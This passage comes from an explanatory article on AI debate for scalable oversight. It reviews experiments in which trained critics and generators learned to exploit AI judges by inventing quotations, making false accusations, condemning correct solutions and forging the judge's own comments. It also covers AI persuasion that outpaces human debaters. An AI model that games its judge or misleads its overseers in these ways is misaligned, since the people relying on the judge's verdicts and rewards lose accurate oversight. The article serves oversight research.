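These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The main experiments limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic in proportion to any excess, but allowed it unlimited private reasoning. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

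Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless such restrictions prevent it. The limits also have a drawback, because a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain.

The critic also became less honest. It earns a reward for every vote against the solution, even when the solution is correct, whereas the game that Irving and colleagues designed never requires a debater to defend a falsehood. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It learned to find real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number should be real or complex. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in principle, since users see only the generator's first answer. They want the critic to attack that answer as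 hard as a motivated lawyer would. This works only if the judge can distinguish real flaws from invented ones.

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one that Wells and others ran in the same year. In that experiment, the generator's answers also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge by condemning nearly every solution in harsh language. When the critic spoke last, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in its final speech. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic developed the same behaviour more slowly with a stronger judge.

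The generator's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. Suppose the judge first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% and 10%. It now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still receives 0.2 more reward on average than a wrong one, so training still favours correct answers. If the difference disappeared, the generator would stop learning to be accurate, and if it reversed, the generator would learn to give wrong answers.

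Differences in design may explain why the critic did more damage in that experiment. It could write up to 768 tokens, roughly four times the longest limit that Kenton and colleagues used, and its judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was a weak model. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that the policy in the other experiment could already solve and evaluate most of the problems, which left it little to learn except persuasion. Wells and others had to shorten its reasoning to leave any room for improvement, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from the policy adapting to that restriction. They also reported runs from only one random seed.

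In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then won by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator write a rebuttal made this judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference. Rebuttals may therefore be most useful when a judge can't check the argument alone.

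An honest critic also has to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, but improved only slowly when its reward was for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tends not to change its initial verdict. Using the known answers was not enough, because the critic's reward still depended on a judge that didn't respond reliably to the truth.

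### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment's experiment, which selects among many debates without updating a model, separates the effect of having a critic from the effect of making it more persuasive. An ideal generator would choose the solution that survives the strongest critique. If $J(a, c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$, that solution achieves

$$\max_a \min_c J(a, c)$$

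Arcadia approximated this with best-of-$n$ selection for both players. If a pool contains $N$ items, ranked from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, best-of-$n$ selects the item with rank $k$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The critic ranks highest the critiques that hurt the generator most. With 50 critiques and $n = 10$, it selects the strongest one 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice.

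The main tests used 28 difficult questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone reduced accuracy on the programming questions, although it raised accuracy on the puzzles by 20 points. Adding a critique generally helped, and it removed the decline in programming. But making the critic choose stronger critiques produced no measurable improvement. A rebuttal helped in programming and puzzles but worsened the selection of formal proofs.

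These results suggest that a developer might do as well with a fixed critic as with self-play. But in preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than having no critic at all. The difference may come from how much the generator can adapt. Best-of-$n$ selects among solutions from an unchanged model, so the generator can't gradually develop a trick that works across thousands of questions. A generator trained with reinforcement learning can, and a fixed critic may fail to expose it. Arcadia lists this as a limitation of its method. Its critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real error, which could make the judge distrust them. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critiques.

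In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also studied debate without training. They asked whether a critic improves the labels that a developer could later use as rewards. Their critic was free to agree with the solution. They compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the model defends an answer it chose itself, so the consultant was never forced to argue for a false answer.

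The table shows the change in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. It also shows how often the judge checked the solution for itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks in consultancy | Judge checks in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
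| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are within statistical noise. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, so the sizes of the changes are less reliable than the finding of which pairs improved. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Every pair met both conditions or neither, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

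In the pairs that improved, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals had no measurable effect.

However, Elasky and colleagues measured critics that had not been trained to win. A reward of $1 - r$ pushes the critic to disagree with every solution, so its disagreement gradually stops being evidence that the solution is wrong. Better labels at the start of training therefore don't guarantee better labels at the end. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards of a different debate game to the theory, trained it with reinforcement learning, and also described misaligned incentives.

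### Cheap verdicts and their quality

An AI judge makes it affordable to collect several verdicts on each debate. Kenton and colleagues used eight votes per debate, which would have taken two hours and cost $40 per debate with human judges. But averaging reduces only random errors. If a comment forged to look like the judge's own persuades it to accept a wrong solution 90% of the time, the average will stay near 0.9 however many votes there are.

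Learning more from each judgement helps only if the policy is learning what the developer wants, and otherwise it can make exploitation of the judge worse. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once and rewarded the one it preferred, keeping the total number of judgements the same. The policy learned to satisfy the judge more efficiently, but it also started exploiting the judge sooner, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

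Learning to exploit a judge may also take less data than learning a real skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of the problems, RLVR's performance on new problems fell by a much larger proportion than RLAIF's reward did. They conclude that learning to persuade a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because one weakness in the judge affects many problems, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect behaviour on all the others.

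AI judges supplied enough verdicts for these experiments, but those verdicts still had to be reliable. Arnesen and colleagues used human verdicts to correct their judge. Kenton and colleagues used no human verdicts on their debates, but they relied on known answers to confirm that the word limits preserved accuracy. A critic that wins nearly every debate would be a warning sign on any task, but an even win rate doesn't show that the judge is right.

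For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, instead of judging the answers used in training. Such audits could be fairly cheap. About 400 human verdicts would be enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often people agree with the AI judge. Ten audits during a training run would take 4,000 verdicts, or 1,000 hours and $20,000 at the rates used earlier. But if the debaters have learned arguments that mislead both people and the AI judge, the two may agree on the wrong answer.

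## Do AI judges and human judges respond to debate in the same way?

Debaters learn whatever wins verdicts from the judge they train with. If people and AI judges respond to the same arguments, cheap AI verdicts can teach debaters roughly what human verdicts would. If they respond differently, debaters learn to persuade an AI judge, and their arguments may affect people in ways that training never tested. Kenton and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a generator without a critic. The generator won by forging comments from the judge, which would be unlikely to fool a person who remembers what they wrote.

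Two judges can be equally accurate and still reward different debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judge the same debates about COVID-19. The people were right 70.1% of the time and the model 69.8%, but they reached the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. Each claim was either true or false, so exactly one of them was right whenever they disagreed. If the accuracy figures hold for the debates that both judged, both were right on about 54% of them and both were wrong on about 14%. On the remaining 32%, a debater training on the model's verdicts would get the opposite reward from the one a person would have given. The observed agreement is only 10 percentage points above the 58% expected from two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors.

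### Short arguments and hidden texts

Early experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY. Human writers argued for a correct or an incorrect answer in at most 500 characters, with short extracts from the story, and earned a bonus for each judge they convinced. The 194 crowdworkers who judged had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They did best when they saw the extracts without the arguments, and worst when they had only the story. The two writers worked separately, so neither could respond to the other's argument.

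*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, added the missing counter-arguments. The group hired writers to produce them, gave judges up to five minutes, and kept only the best 16 of 32 judges. These judges chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. The judges could look through the story themselves, so reading arguments left them less time to look for the answer.

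Debate worked better once researchers hid the story being debated from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review these earlier studies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2023, Michael and others had human debaters argue about a story that only the debaters could read, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. In 2024, Khan and others used language models as debaters, and both people and models as judges. Both kinds of judge benefited, and their verdicts became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive. According to Rahman and colleagues, the human judges were up to 88% accurate.

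When the story is hidden, however, the judge starts near chance and needs facts that only the debaters have, so a debate can help simply by bringing out the relevant passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested model judges on several types of task, some of them with no hidden text. On the tasks without hidden text, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered the question alone. Debate could reduce their accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The distinction between tasks still matters, because an advanced system's advantage over its judge will probably lie more in knowledge and reasoning than in access to a document.

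The COVID-19 experiment was closer to that situation, although its debaters did receive reference sources. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each about 11 minutes long. They answered before and after each session, and could question the debaters between rounds. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

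Rahman and colleagues also tried to make the AI judge more like the people it was replacing by giving it their demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy in debates rose to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with the human judges did not improve. It agreed with them 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% without these details.

### One set of claims, judged by people and models

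The most detailed comparison so far comes from Carro and colleagues. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of specific claims about each. For each pair, they took a true claim from a reliable source and invented a false one of similar length and detail. For example, one true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false claim paired with it is that the country only funded research into such flights and then abandoned them as unworkable.

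Each false claim also fits a false general belief, in this case that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Before the debate, participants stated which general belief they held and which specific claim they thought was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the claims. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time. No text was hidden from the judge, so the debaters' only advantage was that they knew more and argued better.

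The experiment had 507 human participants, but only 92 of them answered the same question before and after judging a single debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people), as 19 switched to the true claim and 4 switched away from it. The increase is statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons in the study ($p = 0.028$).

People began below 50% because of how Carro and colleagues designed the sample and the claims. They kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, and a false general belief led most people to the false specific claim. The 45 people in this group with false general beliefs were right 20.0% of the time at first, compared with 61.7% for the other 47. Debate raised these figures to 44.4% and 70.2%, so the people with false general beliefs still did slightly worse than chance.

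A low starting point can exaggerate a gain. If a quarter of the judges had changed their answers at random, more would have moved from wrong to right than from right to wrong, because more started out wrong. That would explain about 4 of the net gain of 15 people, but not why 35% of those who started out wrong switched and only 11% of those who started out right did. The comparison with consultancy is weaker evidence. Accuracy among the 80 people in that condition fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the debate group finished 9 points ahead, but with groups this small the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points.

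Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges. Some models judged with no special instructions. Others received a prompt that gave them either the true or the false general belief, to imitate the mix of beliefs among people. The table shows accuracy before and after debate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs, half true and half false |
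|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6%* | |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8%* |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | 44.2% → 39.8% |

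The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Three of the commercial models gained significantly in one setting or the other, and only small open models lost significantly. All five commercial models were also more accurate than the human group after debate, so the table doesn't show that people are better judges. The models did better because they already knew most of the answers, which left debate little room to help them and makes these claims a poor test of how a model judges a question it can't answer alone.

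The assigned beliefs were meant to solve this problem, and they produced the clearest difference between judges. People with a false general belief were 24 points more accurate after the debate. Among models given the same false belief, the debate lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1% and of GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%, but raised that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%. However, the people held the belief themselves, while the models were instructed to adopt it and to revise it only for strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of these results may show how a model weighs conflicting instructions rather than how it responds to evidence.

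Some model errors came from the order of the arguments rather than their content. Without an assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. A developer can cancel order bias by having the judge read every debate in both orders, which takes little extra effort with a model but doubles the time a person needs.

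Confidence was also a better sign of accuracy in human judges than in AI judges. Among people who judged a debate, keeping only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. The confidence of models with assigned beliefs mostly followed the belief and was a poor indicator of whether the verdict was right. Some training methods, such as the one Arnesen and colleagues used, turn the judge's confidence into the reward. With these methods, a model that is most confident when it repeats its prior belief would reward debaters for agreeing with it.

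Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. They also consider whether debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not far weaker. That would fit the losses of the small models, and those of Claude Sonnet 4 if it is too close to the debaters in ability. It fits the human results less well, since the gap in ability was presumably largest between the debaters and a layperson. Elasky and colleagues propose a more specific condition, that the critic must be better than the judge at recognising correct answers, but they tested it only on models.

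The results from human judges also have limits. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves, and no experts in the ten fields checked them. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether the debates taught people anything beyond the point in dispute. Discussion among several judges made them more confident but no more accurate. Majority votes in groups of three were right 62.5% of the time, about 4 points better than individual verdicts in the same experiments, but they took three times as much human time.

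### Persuasive skill and human judges

Human verdicts are a good training signal only if people favour true arguments over skilful false ones, and they often don't when no opponent is present. In 140 consultancies in the COVID-19 experiment, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still gave the right answer at the end in only 49.3% of these consultancies.

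In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied AI persuasion in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about political issues. AI systems changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the 56 debaters included four world champions and had three weeks to prepare. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied their own transcripts, but this did not significantly improve their results.

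The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could also barely tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the impression that the persuader had lied.

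If debaters trained on the verdicts of judges like these, they could learn to make as many claims as possible, true or false. A word limit would restrict that strategy, much as limits on the critic did when Kenton and colleagues trained with an AI judge. The timing of the verdict may matter too. Of the 12.9-point shift the AI produced in political attitudes, 1.9 points remained five to ten months later. A judge who decides as soon as the debate ends rewards the whole initial effect, including the part that would have faded.

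These conversations had no opponent, and the political positions had no correct answer, so they can't show how often a skilled liar would win a debate. The available evidence suggests that an opponent gives people some protection. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 22.5% of people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after consultancy, compared with 4.3% after debate. Among the judges with mainstream views about COVID-19, the figures were 22.9% and 8.6%.

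However, none of these studies with human judges trained debaters over many rounds on human verdicts. People judged fixed debates, written by people or by models that had not learned from those people's earlier decisions. Carro and colleagues point out that their results describe average debates, not the worst ones an adversarial debater could find. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, their AI judge looked much more reliable at the start than later. Human judges might remain more reliable, but an accuracy of 58% or 70% on untrained debaters doesn't show that they would.

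### How often do people agree with each other?

Disagreement among people limits how closely an AI judge can match them. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a test in which people picked the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An AI judge matched the majority in 72.0% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority averages out individual quirks and so is easier to match than one person. On average, 65.2% of people sided with the majority, so even a judge that always made the majority's choice would agree with a single person only about 65% of the time.

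A raw agreement rate can also flatter a judge. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose an AI judge and a person agree on 90% of debates. If each picks either side half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If they are instead checking solutions to problems and each accepts 90% of them, chance agreement is 82%, so the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

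On some tasks, AI judges reach human levels of agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 AI judges with human annotators on 1,994 items, none of which were debates. The annotators had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other, and 27 of the models agreed with them at a similar level. Another nine had scores that correlated strongly with the human ones but fell short on kappa. Rating debate speeches is closer to judging a debate, and *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) reports that some models agreed with people on this task about as well as people agreed with each other, although strong models tended to give lower scores. Lower scores do no harm in a zero-sum game if the judge is equally strict with both debaters, because the reward depends on the difference between their scores.

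### Checking an AI judge against people

A developer who wants to train with an AI judge can measure its agreement with people directly by having both judge the same debates. If they agree on a fraction $p$ of all debates, the number needed to estimate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For an agreement rate of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives

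$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 380$$

The audits in the previous section needed about as many verdicts for a wider margin of five points, because that estimate allowed for an agreement rate near 50%, which requires the most verdicts. The table shows how the time and money needed for a three-point margin grow as agreement falls, assuming each human verdict takes 15 minutes and costs $5.

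| Agreement rate | Debates judged by both | Human hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 380 | 96 | $1,900 |
| 80% | 680 | 170 | $3,400 |
| 68%, as in the COVID-19 debates | 930 | 230 | $4,600 |

The number is small enough that a developer could repeat the test during training, but the result depends on how they run it:

1. They should draw the debates at random from the newest training games, since the debaters' arguments keep changing.
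2. The human judges should not see the AI's verdict, which could influence their own.
3. A second person should judge the same debates, to show how much agreement is possible. This doubles the human time to about 190 hours in the 90% case.
4. Some of the questions should have known answers. In the COVID-19 experiment, people and the model were apparently both wrong on about one debate in seven, and a pure agreement test would count every one of those as a success.

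A new argument that fools only the AI judge can still go unnoticed in the overall agreement rate. If debaters use it in 1% of games, agreement falls by at most one percentage point, which is well within the margin of error. Training will then make the argument more common, because it wins games.

The disagreements between the AI judge and the human judges are more informative than the agreement rate. At 90% agreement, a sample of 380 debates contains about 38 disagreements, which one person can read in a day or two. If the disagreements are random, the AI judge should favour the longer speech in about half of them. If it favours the longer speech in 30 of the 38, the probability of a result at least that lopsided arising by chance is roughly 1 in 4,000, and the debaters are probably already learning to write longer speeches.

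## Can a training method learn more from each human verdict?

Many human verdicts give a reward model almost no new information. A person may spend 15 minutes judging a debate whose winner the model could already predict. Developers can avoid some of this waste by choosing which debates people judge. They can also ask the judge for more than the winner, or use a model that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one.

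### Choosing what people judge

Suppose a reward model gives Alice a 50% chance of winning a debate. Human judges may be split, so that another verdict would add little, or the model may have trained on too few similar debates, so that a verdict would help. An ensemble can distinguish these cases, which a single prediction can't. It consists of several reward models trained on the same verdicts but with different random starting parameters. Their predictions are usually similar for familiar debates and different for unfamiliar ones.

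If the $K$ members of an ensemble predict that Alice wins with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, a verdict is expected to give

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

bits of information about which members are right. Here $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures how uncertain a prediction is. If all four members of an ensemble predict 50%, a verdict gives 0 bits. If two predict 90% and two predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but a verdict gives 0.53 bits. Many algorithms use the variance of the predictions instead, which is simpler to compute.

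The second term in the formula is large when a person's answer would be hard to predict even if the developer knew which member was right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that selecting by information gain therefore tends to favour questions that people find easier to answer. It also warns that automatic selection can produce unnatural questions, such as a choice between a very bad attempt and an irrelevant one.

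*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with language models. For each prompt, a small model wrote 100 candidate answers, and an ensemble of ten reward models helped choose two of them for comparison. One method, infomax, chose the pair for which the ensemble's predictions had the highest variance. Another, double Thompson sampling, picked an ensemble member at random and took the answer it scored highest, then repeated this until it found a different second answer.

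Infomax did well at first but then fell behind, possibly because it used verdicts on answers already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling compares only answers that some member rates highest. With about 3,000 verdicts, it matched the performance that randomly chosen pairs reached with 30,000. These verdicts improved only the reward model, which then picked the best of 100 answers from an unchanged language model.

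Theory also supports concentrating on the best answers. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, propose asking about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified setting, they prove that the total shortfall from ideal behaviour over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta$ is a setting of the algorithm. With $\beta = 1$, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes eight times as many rounds. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead gives a guarantee in which the number of labels depends on how hard the particular problem is.

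### From 200,000 verdicts to 20,000

In a larger experiment by much of the same group, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model as well. Each batch proceeded as follows:

1. The policy, a model with 9 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, an ensemble of 100 members predicted the preferred answer in all 120 possible pairs.
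3. A simulated rater compared the two answers on which the predictions varied most.
4. The reward model learned from the 64 verdicts, and the policy trained on the reward model's predictions before the next batch began.

One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a verdict on it would have been nearly useless. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

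With fewer than 20,000 verdicts, this method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. But ordinary RLHF collected all its verdicts on answers the policy wrote before RLHF began. The tenfold saving therefore combines the benefits of choosing pairs and of updating both models after every batch. Asghari and colleagues also had to add a small positive constant to each training signal, because performance otherwise collapsed partway through training.

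They project that the saving would reach a factor of 1,000 after a million verdicts. To make this projection, they fit the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each method, where $w$ is the win rate against the starting policy after $n$ verdicts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Under this formula, the saving grows as $n^{\rho - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the two methods' values of $b$. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 verdicts to 1,000 at a million, $\rho$ must be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million would be only about 230. The projection also assumes that the curve for ordinary RLHF continues to a billion verdicts, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment.

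Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use an ensemble to decide which prompts need a rater at all. Each member votes for its favourite among 20 answers. If a fraction $\hat p_j$ of the members votes for answer $j$, the disagreement is

$$VE = -\sum_j \hat p_j \ln \hat p_j$$

Disagreement is 0 when the ensemble's vote is unanimous and 0.69 when it splits evenly between two answers. The rater labels the prompts with high disagreement, and the ensemble labels the rest. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the rater's, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

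On three small models, AERO used 43% to 49% as many rater labels as online DPO, which updates the policy on fresh comparisons but doesn't select them. AERO's final models also scored higher on AlpacaEval, a test with a separate AI judge. Choosing the same proportion of prompts at random worked less well, so the gain didn't come only from using fewer labels.

Selecting pairs doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no significant improvement in win rate over random pairs, even though selection made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. Selection did prevent some severe losses of general ability in the weakest model. The result is weak evidence against ensembles, because the method tested didn't use one. Among prompts on which the policy was uncertain what to write, it chose the pairs whose implied scores were furthest apart, whereas ensemble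 methods choose pairs the ensemble can't yet rank. But Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable pretrained model's answers may already vary enough for random pairs to teach it most of what it needs, and this could apply to ensembles too.

| Experiment | Compared with | Verdicts needed | Who gave the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Random pairs | About 3,000 instead of 30,000 | A reward model |
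| Asghari and colleagues | RLHF on answers collected in advance | Under 20,000 instead of 200,000 | A reward model |
| Singhal and colleagues | Online DPO | 18,300 to 31,500 instead of 38,400 to 64,000 | A reward model |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs | No significant saving | Reward models and language models |

### Simulated raters and real people

All the savings in the table come from simulated raters. In the first two experiments, the raters choose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward models that learn from them use the same formula, so the noise in the verdicts has exactly the form that the method is designed for. In the 2024 experiment, the simulator gives the same answer to a repeated question about 62% of the time, roughly as often as a judge who sided with the more popular answer 75% of the time. AERO's rater has no noise. Real judges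 get tired, misread arguments and share habits such as trusting confident speakers.

Real judges also differ from each other. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which relies mainly on synthetic labels, suggests that its algorithms may struggle with labels from many people because these can mix several different preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the choice of judge as part of the selection problem. Some methods give each judge $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$, so that the judge prefers $A$ with probability

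$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j (r_A - r_B)}}$$

If one side scores 1 point higher, a judge with $\beta_j = 2$ chooses it 88% of the time, and one with $\beta_j = 0.5$ chooses it 62% of the time. By the earlier formula for the information in a verdict, the more reliable judge provides about 11 times as much. But a developer needs some questions with known answers to estimate reliability, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

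There is some evidence from robotics. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method that uses comparisons to clarify the features of a task that a person's earlier teaching left unclear, and tells the person which features to consider. In simulation, the targeted questions did up to 30.8% better than standard active selection when few questions were available. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. Explanations could be risky in debate, because telling a judge what to consider may also influence the verdict.

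Selection uses more computing, but this matters less when verdicts are expensive. At Arcadia Alignment's price of a cent per debate, a developer could generate 16 debates and have a person judge only the most informative one for an extra 15 cents. If a verdict costs $5, selection pays for itself if it saves 3% of the verdicts, excluding the cost of running the ensemble.

### Scores, confidence and written reasons

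A judge who has spent 12 minutes reading a debate can add a score in a few seconds. To see how much this helps, suppose the real difference in quality between the two sides varies from debate to debate with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and the judge's impression of it has random error with standard deviation $\sigma_n$. If both follow a normal distribution, a score that reports the impression exactly provides

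$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

bits of information about the difference. A choice of winner reports only which side the impression favoured, so it provides less.

| Judge's error compared with the real variation | Winner only | Score | Score compared with winner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.54 bits | 1.16 bits | 2.2 times |
| Equal | 0.28 bits | 0.50 bits | 1.8 times |
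| Twice as large | 0.10 bits | 0.16 bits | 1.6 times |

A score could therefore give as much information as about two ordinary verdicts. The real gain would be smaller because people use scales differently, so one judge's 0.3 may mean the same as another's 0.8. A score also reflects the judge's biases.

Irving and colleagues note that picking a winner can sometimes replace giving scores. If results vary enough by chance, a debater's win rate over many debates changes gradually with its quality. However, measuring a win rate takes many verdicts, and the developer is trying to use fewer.

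Stated confidence shows which verdicts to trust. A judge who is right 75% of the time provides 0.19 bits per verdict about which answer is correct. Suppose this judge is actually right 90% of the time on half the debates and 60% on the other half, and can say which are which. The average then rises to 0.28 bits, an increase of almost half. People have some of this ability, as the experiment by Carro and colleagues showed. To encourage honest answers, a developer could include some questions with known answers and reduce the judge's pay by an amount proportional to

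$$(c - z)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated probability that an answer is correct, and $z$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A judge earns the most on average by stating the probability they actually believe.

Judges could also state their confidence after every statement. Irving and colleagues suggest this as a way to check whether a debate is converging, since the method isn't working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. The same numbers could help assign credit. For example, the judge's confidence in Alice might start at 50%, rise to 70% after her first statement, fall to 40% after Bob's reply and end at 65% after her second statement.

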